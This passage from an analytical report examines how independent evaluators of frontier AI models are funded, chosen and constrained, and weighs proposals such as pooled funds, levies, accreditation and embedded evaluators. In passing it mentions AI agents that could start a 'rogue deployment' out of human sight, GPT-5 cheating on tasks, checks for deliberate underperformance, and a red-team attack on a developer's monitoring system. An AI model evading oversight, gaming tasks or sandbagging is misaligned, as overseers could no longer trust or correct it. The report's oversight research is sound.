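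There is still a reasonable case for the change. If a nonprofit had to turn away work for lack of money, some models would get less testing. Income from companies that use coding agents could also make Apollo less dependent on the developers it evaluates. Apollo doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from each group.

### What developers control without paying

Developers have had very different degrees of control over what METR publishes, although it took no fee for any of the work below.

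| Work | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Keep the findings private, since METR had no right to disclose them |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Withdraw without public notice, or redact its non-public information, but not veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve METR's post |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information except the scope and main terms of the work |

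These differences came from METR's agreement with the developer. Money can't explain them, because METR charged no fee in any of these cases. In the early tests, METR had signed nondisclosure agreements and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It later asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* without needing the companies' approval, but a month later it accepted an approval clause for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In return, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). An evaluator that insisted on full editorial freedom might have received much less access.

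Without a developer's permission, METR can evaluate only models that are already public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. No client had asked for those three reports, so METR relied on donations to produce them, but donations could not have given it access to an unreleased model from OpenAI.

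Access also limits what METR's staff can say in public. METR tells them to base comments about developers only on public information and to avoid sweeping judgements outside official communications. They may say, for example, that a developer's safety policy lacks a particular component, but they should not say that a developer has nothing close to a certain level of ability, because a listener might infer what METR had seen in confidence. This is a reasonable condition of access to confidential information, but it prevents some of the best-informed people outside the developers from speaking freely about them.

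### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down.

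METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public version. Until it gave that approval, the company could withdraw from the exercise for any reason, and METR would not have told the public that it had withdrawn. A company could therefore have read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

If a company can withdraw without readers being told, a report can mislead them even when every line is accurate. Suppose five companies had taken part and the one with the worst results had left. The public report would have covered the other four, and readers would not have known about the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have kept it hidden if it had. The option to withdraw also gave each company leverage, because it could threaten to pull its information if it disliked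 a passage.

METR is unusually frank about why it accepted these terms. It says its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced both the exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. This is ordinary caution if METR held flattering claims to the same standard, but it mentions dropping only unflattering ones.

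METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is probably a greater loss to readers, because a regulator deciding which company to examine first would want to know which had the weakest monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

An unpaid evaluator can still lose future access to models. In the earlier condition for when an evaluator benefits from softening, rF > qL, F is then the value of that access rather than of future fees. For an organisation whose purpose is to study the most advanced models, access may be worth more than any contract. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

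The comment was probably right about the pilot, but developers increasingly need credible evaluators too. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI invited METR back twice after its first visit and gave it a more complete set of transcripts when METR pointed out gaps. A report that METR had called incomplete would have done less to restore trust in OpenAI.

In that investigation, METR also had a motive for restraint that had little to do with its own interests. It worried that a harsh report on a developer that had volunteered for scrutiny might discourage others from volunteering, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgement in drafting and negotiating redactions. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. A government inspector with a legal right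 of entry would have less reason to worry about discouraging cooperation.

METR still publishes serious criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

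Anthropic kept working with METR after the criticism. METR published a pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. Anthropic may have accepted the criticism more easily because METR agreed with the overall conclusion. A finding that the model was too dangerous to release would test the relationship much more.

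### Staff and donors with ties to developers

Refusing fees does not address conflicts of interest among staff who used to work for a developer or hope to work for one. METR deliberately recruits people whom developers would also like to hire, so staff are likely to move between METR and developers in both directions. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. Disclosure works better for past jobs and current shares than for a researcher's unstated hope of joining a developer.

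Donors can also have ties to developers. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, argues that much of the money for independent AI safety work comes from a small group with links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, which the commentary identifies as the field's largest funder. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

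METR lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of money. Its published rule covers AI companies and their employees but, as worded, not outside investors like Tallinn. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows no sign of favouritism. The commentary itself credits METR with seeking donors outside the usual circle, and it found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

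The commentary is a weak source for totals because it gives $336 million both as the amount Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety since 2017 and as the amount for all causes since 2011. Its account of who works where is easier to check, and the tie it describes could soon matter more, with Anthropic's seven co-founders having pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. METR could not accept a donation from them directly, but it does accept money from pooled funds, whose managers choose the recipients. It is less clear whether METR's rule would apply if a co-founder gave to such a fund.

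### The price of refusing

According to Barnes's appeal, the main drawback of refusing developer money is that it makes hiring harder. Developers increasingly base their arguments for the safety of their models on details of how they trained them. To judge those arguments, METR needs researchers who follow the latest technical work, and many of them could get jobs at the developers. Barnes described growing the team as the central constraint on METR's research and said that limited fundraising held back recruitment while AI companies' pay was rising fast.

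The gap has narrowed since. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, and its *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with helping it hire researchers and experienced managers. But developers may also give employees shares that could make them rich, which a nonprofit cannot do. METR therefore has to appeal to people who value its mission or independence enough to give up that chance.

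METR's capacity is still small for the work. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, carried out the Hugging Face investigation in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI. More donations could have paid for more people, but OpenAI decided how long the team could stay. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation.

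Donations can also disappear quickly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. A single year's figure can exaggerate the problem, because a nonprofit may receive a large grant in one year and spend it over several. Still, relying on a few big donors can leave a nonprofit as vulnerable as a firm with few clients.

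Donors have less reason than a developer to care how one model scores, because a foundation has no product launch to lose if METR finds a fault. Some donors may still prefer alarming results because they fear AI. Donor funding also gives METR more say over what it studies, and METR considers independent funding crucial to pursuing the research it thinks most promising.

### Three evaluators of GPT-5

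METR, Apollo Research and Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and each has a different payment policy. The METR and Irregular reports are the easiest to compare.

| | METR | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could GPT-5 or slightly better models cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or copying themselves beyond human control? | How well does GPT-5 perform hacking tasks? |
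| Access | The model, its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | The model, tested on Irregular's own challenges |
| Main finding | Such risks were unlikely | Better than earlier models at planning and carrying out attacks, but unreliable |
| Criticism | Many cases of cheating on tasks | The model sometimes found the right approach and failed to act on it |
| Payment | None, under METR's standing policy | Not mentioned |

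METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the checklist helped establish whether the test results were misleading. METR also used AI to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR staff member Lucas Sato later listed what METR had redacted: details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that OpenAI had received on 1 August, six days before METR published. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

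Irregular tested evasion, attacks on networks and the discovery of software flaws. Its short public summary contains no scores and refers readers to four pages of OpenAI's system card for more detail. In the summary, Irregular writes that OpenAI "asked" for the evaluation but doesn't mention a fee. Irregular was probably paid, since it is a business and OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors.

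Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for scheming, but the only Apollo report on OpenAI's list of published assessments is the earlier one on o1. Apollo's usual policy suggests that it charged a market price for the GPT-5 work, but the policy allows exceptions.

METR and Irregular both published fairly reassuring conclusions. METR thought a catastrophe unlikely, and Irregular thought GPT-5 fell short of a dependable hacking tool. Both may have been right. Even if METR had been harsher, as one might expect of the unpaid evaluator, that would have proved little about the effect of payment, because the two evaluations differed in many other ways.

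OpenAI's control over publication makes the comparison even less informative. If OpenAI smoothed the wording of both reports, it could have removed a real difference between the paid and unpaid evaluators before anyone outside saw it. It is also unclear which result OpenAI, as Irregular's client, would have preferred. Hacking skill is dangerous, but it also indicates a capable model, and OpenAI was about to sell GPT-5 to programmers.

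The same uncertainty affects Irregular's later work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm that routinely hid dangers to please its client would be unlikely to announce a sharp rise in hacking ability. But both companies also had reason to welcome the result, which advertises OpenAI's progress and Irregular's new test.

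## Other ways to pay and appoint evaluators

Under the client-pays model, a developer chooses its evaluator, pays it, and controls much of its report through the contract. Donors pay METR instead, but developers still decide whether to give it access and often what it can publish. The main alternatives move or limit these three powers in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls the report |
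|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays model | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Levy set by law | A fund administrator | Developers jointly | The evaluator and a public overseer |
| Regulator's order | The regulator, if it uses its power to appoint | The developer | Mostly the regulator |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer |
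| Business customers | The customers | The customers | The customers, within the developer's terms of use |
| Assignment by lot | Chance, among qualified firms | Any of the above | No change |
| Accreditation alone | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Mostly the developer |

### A pooled industry fund

In a pooled fund, developers pay into one account and the fund hires the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start one. The plan follows the example of TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It later grew into a network that also inspects cars.

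Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund for evaluations. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would rotate evaluators after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

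Under this plan, the fund chooses and pays the evaluator instead of the individual developer doing so. The plan does not settle who controls the report, so a developer could still refuse access unless it can approve the report before publication.

The main weakness is capture by the companies that pay for the fund. They might influence which evaluators qualify and which methods the fund accepts, and they might all prefer undemanding ones. A captured fund could be worse for an outspoken evaluator than the present market, where an evaluator that upsets one developer can still work for its rivals. If it upset the only fund, it would lose work from every developer at once.

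A voluntary fund also lasts only as long as its members want it to. Kalkar and colleagues discuss the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, and a separate set of trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta is its only funder.

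### A levy set by law

A levy is a pooled fund that developers must pay into. Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to create two bodies and make developers pay in advance. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and check their work. A fund administrator, governed separately, would collect the fees, assign evaluators to developers and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator.

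The administrator would keep some of the money in a protected reserve for incidents, repeat tests and disputed findings. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Evaluators would be paid at agreed stages, such as when they delivered their evidence, and would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on two American precedents that support only part of this plan. Public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of financial auditors, but they still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they generally run or commission the trials that the agency reviews. Both cases show that a law can make an industry pay for its overseers, but neither involves a central fund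 that picks and pays the people who do the audits or trials.

To estimate how much a levy might buy, suppose four developers pay 0.05% of their yearly capital spending on AI, the rate that Koivula and Tlaie use. The administrator spends 60% of the money on planned evaluations, 20% on re-checks and incidents, and 20% on research, public reporting and running costs. Each evaluation or re-check costs $3 million, which is a guess because real prices are secret.

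| Developer | Yearly AI capital spending | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| A | $120 billion | $60 million |
| B | $90 billion | $45 million |
| C | $60 billion | $30 million |
| D | $30 billion | $15 million |
| Total | $300 billion | $150 million |

The fund could then pay for 30 evaluations and 10 re-checks a year. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker in which leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so four developers would release about 24 models a year. If each model needed separate tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, the fund would have to pay for 72 evaluations rather than 30, at a cost of $216 million. If planned evaluations still received 60% of the levy, it would have to raise $360 million, at a rate of 0.12%. Developer A would pay $144 million, still a tiny fraction of its spending.

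The choice of what to tax may matter more than the rate. Some developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent does not count as capital spending. If Developer D rented most of its computers and spent only $3 billion on its own equipment, its contribution would fall from $15 million to $1.5 million, even though its models would be just as dangerous. A levy on all spending on computing power, owned or rented, would avoid this problem.

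The example also shows the advantage of making payment compulsory. Developer A provides 40% of the money, so it could threaten to leave a voluntary fund whenever it disliked an evaluator. Under a levy, it would have to lobby the legislature instead, which is harder but still quite possible. The main weakness of a levy is therefore political. It needs a new law and a new public body, and whoever approves the budget could underfund the body or staff it with allies. Kalkar and colleagues propose independent approval of the budget and a published yearly audit of the fund, which would make abuse easier to detect.

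### Insurers and business customers

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money when a model causes harm, so it has a reason to want accurate tests. It could choose and pay the evaluator itself, and would then probably control the report too. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a milder version, in which insurers give large discounts to developers that undergo credible assessments. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator, but the insurer would decide which assessments qualified for the discount.

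An insurer worries only about losses its policy covers. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster is no worse for the insurer than a $1 billion one, so the insurer has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger disaster. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI failures, unlike car accidents, could be global, and they consider strong liability laws necessary for insurance to work. An insurer has no reason to test for risks its policies exclude, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks.

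Hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI want to know how a model behaves in their own work, which a test for biological weapons would not show. Kalkar and colleagues want such organisations to make independent evaluation part of their purchasing and eventually contribute to the pooled fund. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy for areas such as health and defence.

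If customers commissioned their own tests, people who suffer when a product fails would choose and pay the evaluators. But customers normally can't see an unreleased model or the developer's records. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software supplier for data about its own automated system and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. Customers also have little reason to pay for tests of harm to strangers, or to publish results that their competitors could use for free.

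### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

A regulator can choose the evaluator while the company pays. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Either the authority or the bank appoints the expert, and the bank pays in both cases. Because this system sometimes leaves the choice to the bank, a similar law for AI would need to specify who appoints the evaluator.

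To assign evaluators well, a regulator needs staff who can tell a strong evaluator from a weak one and who can withstand pressure from a government that wants its national companies to succeed. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to place the overseer outside government, partly because of political changes and limits on public salaries.

Choosing evaluators by lottery needs less judgement and is harder to corrupt. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, random assignment was one of several changes that together made auditors more honest. But a lottery works best with many interchangeable evaluators, and AI testing has few. A draw for a difficult hacking test might include only two or three firms, one of which may have helped to train the model. The winner might also sell the developer other services, as Alice does to Google, and so still have a reason to be lenient.

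Kalkar and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a test plan to a committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules. The committee would consider expertise, security and staffing first, and compare prices only among the plans that met its requirements. If several evaluators qualified, it would divide the work among them by rotation or open competition. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose its own.

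None of these methods works unless the evaluator has a right of access. A developer that can refuse to let the assigned evaluator see an unreleased model can keep refusing until it is assigned an evaluator it likes. Kalkar and colleagues propose binding arbitration for disputes over access. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

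### Accreditation with re-checks

Accreditation limits a developer's choice to evaluators that an outside body has approved. By itself, it still lets the developer pick the most lenient approved evaluator, pay it, and negotiate over publication. The US government officially recognized the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgage bonds before 2008, and Gujarat's regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports, but neither arrangement prevented overly favorable results.

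Re-checks make accreditation more useful because evaluators then have reason to fear that bad work will be caught. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the oversight body would review randomly chosen evaluations, important ones, and those that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new work and could lose its licence.

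They also propose testing individual evaluators, as forensic laboratories test their staff. Where possible, testers would include simulated cases in an evaluator's ordinary work without identifying them. A model with a planted flaw would be a good test case.

Accreditors need a standard to enforce, but the science of evaluation is still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. An early standard could reward evaluators for following a checklist. It could also protect established firms, which can handle the paperwork, from newcomers with better methods. Kalkar and colleagues propose reducing these problems by licensing evaluators only for particular kinds of work, scaling the requirements to a firm's size, and adding requirements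 as methods improve.

### Private auditors under public oversight

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the fullest case for combining accreditation with private auditors. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough technical skill, staff and speed to check frontier developers. They want a mix of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, supervised by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to that body's standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

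They also describe four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. The lowest level, roughly the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the developer says. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier developers generally. For the leading companies, they recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody yet has the technology or organisation to do this.

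In this scheme the overseer takes some control over how auditors work and report, but the developer could still choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model and call for urgent research into alternatives. That is reasonable given the thin evidence, but it leaves the plan's largest conflict of interest in place for now. Auditors would still have a reason to be lenient with the developers that pay them, and the overseer would have to catch that leniency after the fact.

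Closer access makes an auditor more independent in one important respect, because an auditor that can read training records and interview staff has less need to trust the developer's account. But if access depends on the developer's goodwill, an auditor that needs more access has more to lose by offending the developer. Standard terms, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would reduce that pressure by making access depend less on goodwill.

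Kalkar and colleagues go further and would not let developers choose or pay their evaluators. The evaluator would set out what access it needs. Closer access would therefore threaten independence less, since a developer could not withdraw it in retaliation. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings, as would a regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. Insurers and businesses that use the model would get the parts relevant to them. The public would get only combined results from many evaluations and a short statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limits, so people might learn that a model had failed without learning how badly. Most of the bodies in the plan don't exist yet or have no mandate to oversee AI evaluators.

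### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most direct commitment to outside testing, but it applies only to signatories. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes their commitment to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. A developer can skip the outside test only if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

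Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The Code sets no threshold for the share of income from one client that makes an evaluator dependent on it. It also lets the developer appoint the evaluator and doesn't specify who should pay, so a commercial evaluator that gets a modest share of its income from the developer could probably qualify.

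The Code is also vague about access. It calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to black-box, gray-box and white-box access. On that reading, a developer could sometimes meet its commitment by letting an evaluator do little more than send requests and read the answers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Neither law requires developers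 to hire evaluators or sets rules on who pays them.

Other American laws and bills would license private evaluators, often under the name "independent verification organisations". The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 survey.

| Measure | Status | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
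| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No, it is a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No body specified |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

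The survey names an approving body for most of these measures but no fund to pay evaluators under any of them. Illinois comes closest to addressing payment. It requires each large developer to "retain" an auditor, so the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, but the auditor must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. That phrase can't rule out fees, because then no developer could hire an auditor. It must rule out something narrower, such as owning shares or relying heavily on one client. Auditors will need to know before 2028 what it prohibits.

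Connecticut gives companies an incentive to be evaluated but doesn't require it. Its pilot will approve up to five evaluators, and a company that passes an assessment by one of them can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. This makes a pass more valuable, which gives companies more reason to choose a lenient evaluator unless the state checks the evaluators' work.

The Illinois audit checks a developer's compliance with the law rather than testing its models. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The Massachusetts Senate passed it in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill will lapse if they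 don't agree by 5 January 2027.

The federal proposals are also running out of time, since unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027. The Great American AI Act would introduce outside audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it. The draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This might encourage them to publish harsh findings, but it would remove one of the penalties for careless work.

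### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. This lets them see more, but the developer may still choose them, pay them and control their reports.

The case for embedding evaluators within a developer is strongest for risks that arise inside the company. An evaluator who sends requests to a model from outside can't tell whether the developer properly monitors the AI agents that write its code. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. It recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months, from which the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information.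 Serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board and, if that failed, to a government body.

Anthropic now hosts or plans to host embedded evaluators under two payment arrangements. Under one, METR takes no fee and has had a team of six there since October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Donors therefore control the funding and METR controls most of what is published, but Anthropic chose METR and provides the desks and computers.

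Anthropic both chooses Accenture as an evaluator and pays it. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and Stanciuc notes that it would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's evaluation fees are small compared with its total revenue, but the companies have other ties. Anthropic (2025) announced a larger partnership in December 2025, with plans for a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture would find Claude harder to sell to its clients if its own evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous.

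Apollo Research's version places a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo normally charges the organisations it works for, so its staff may have an employee's access but a contractor's interest in winning more work. The longer stay gives them time to follow up on surprises, which a one-week test does not, but also time to make friends and start seeing problems as OpenAI's staff do.

Closer access strengthens an evaluator's independence of method, because the evaluator can check claims it would otherwise have to accept, but it tends to weaken independence in other ways. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests protecting secrets by supervising evaluators' activity and limiting what they take off the premises. These precautions are reasonable, but they could show the developer what the evaluators are investigating and leave it with most of the evidence. Other researchers also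 can't easily repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Kalkar and colleagues are more critical, arguing that embedding evaluators on developers' terms encourages everyone to see evaluation as a service to developers, and that disputes over publication already threaten its independence. Supporters can point to banks and nuclear plants, where inspectors also work on site. But those inspectors have legal powers, whereas embedded AI evaluators are there by invitation. With a legal right to stay, evaluators could criticize developers much more freely.

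### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require both outside testing and embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes basing legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He argues that Anthropic can move competitors towards safer practices by adopting them first, and that it has already taken steps towards these principles.

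A duty to test means developers can no longer refuse evaluation. This is a larger change than any of the voluntary schemes make, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But the duty does not determine who chooses the tester. If developers could meet it by hiring a firm of their choice, as in Illinois, the law would guarantee business for commercial evaluators without reducing their main conflict of interest.

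Critics have attacked Amodei's motives from opposite directions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the series' earlier September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". In June, Axios had predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei's calls for mandatory testing would bring accusations that he was trying to lock in Anthropic's lead.

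The charge has some merit, because a company with $1 billion to spend on evaluation can afford mandatory tests more easily than a new competitor can. Legislators could answer much of it by requiring tests only of the largest developers and scaling the fees, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Karpf's objection that developers shouldn't police themselves calls instead for a public body to appoint the evaluators and decide what counts as a failure.

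That second decision may matter as much as the choice of evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress in October. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic could still have to apply a threshold that Anthropic helped write.

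The effect of Amodei's plan on embedded evaluators' independence depends on whose permission they need. A law that gave publicly appointed evaluators a right of entry would let them work inside a developer without needing to please it. If the law only required developers to host an evaluator, a paid contractor would gain deeper access but would also have a longer and more valuable contract to lose.
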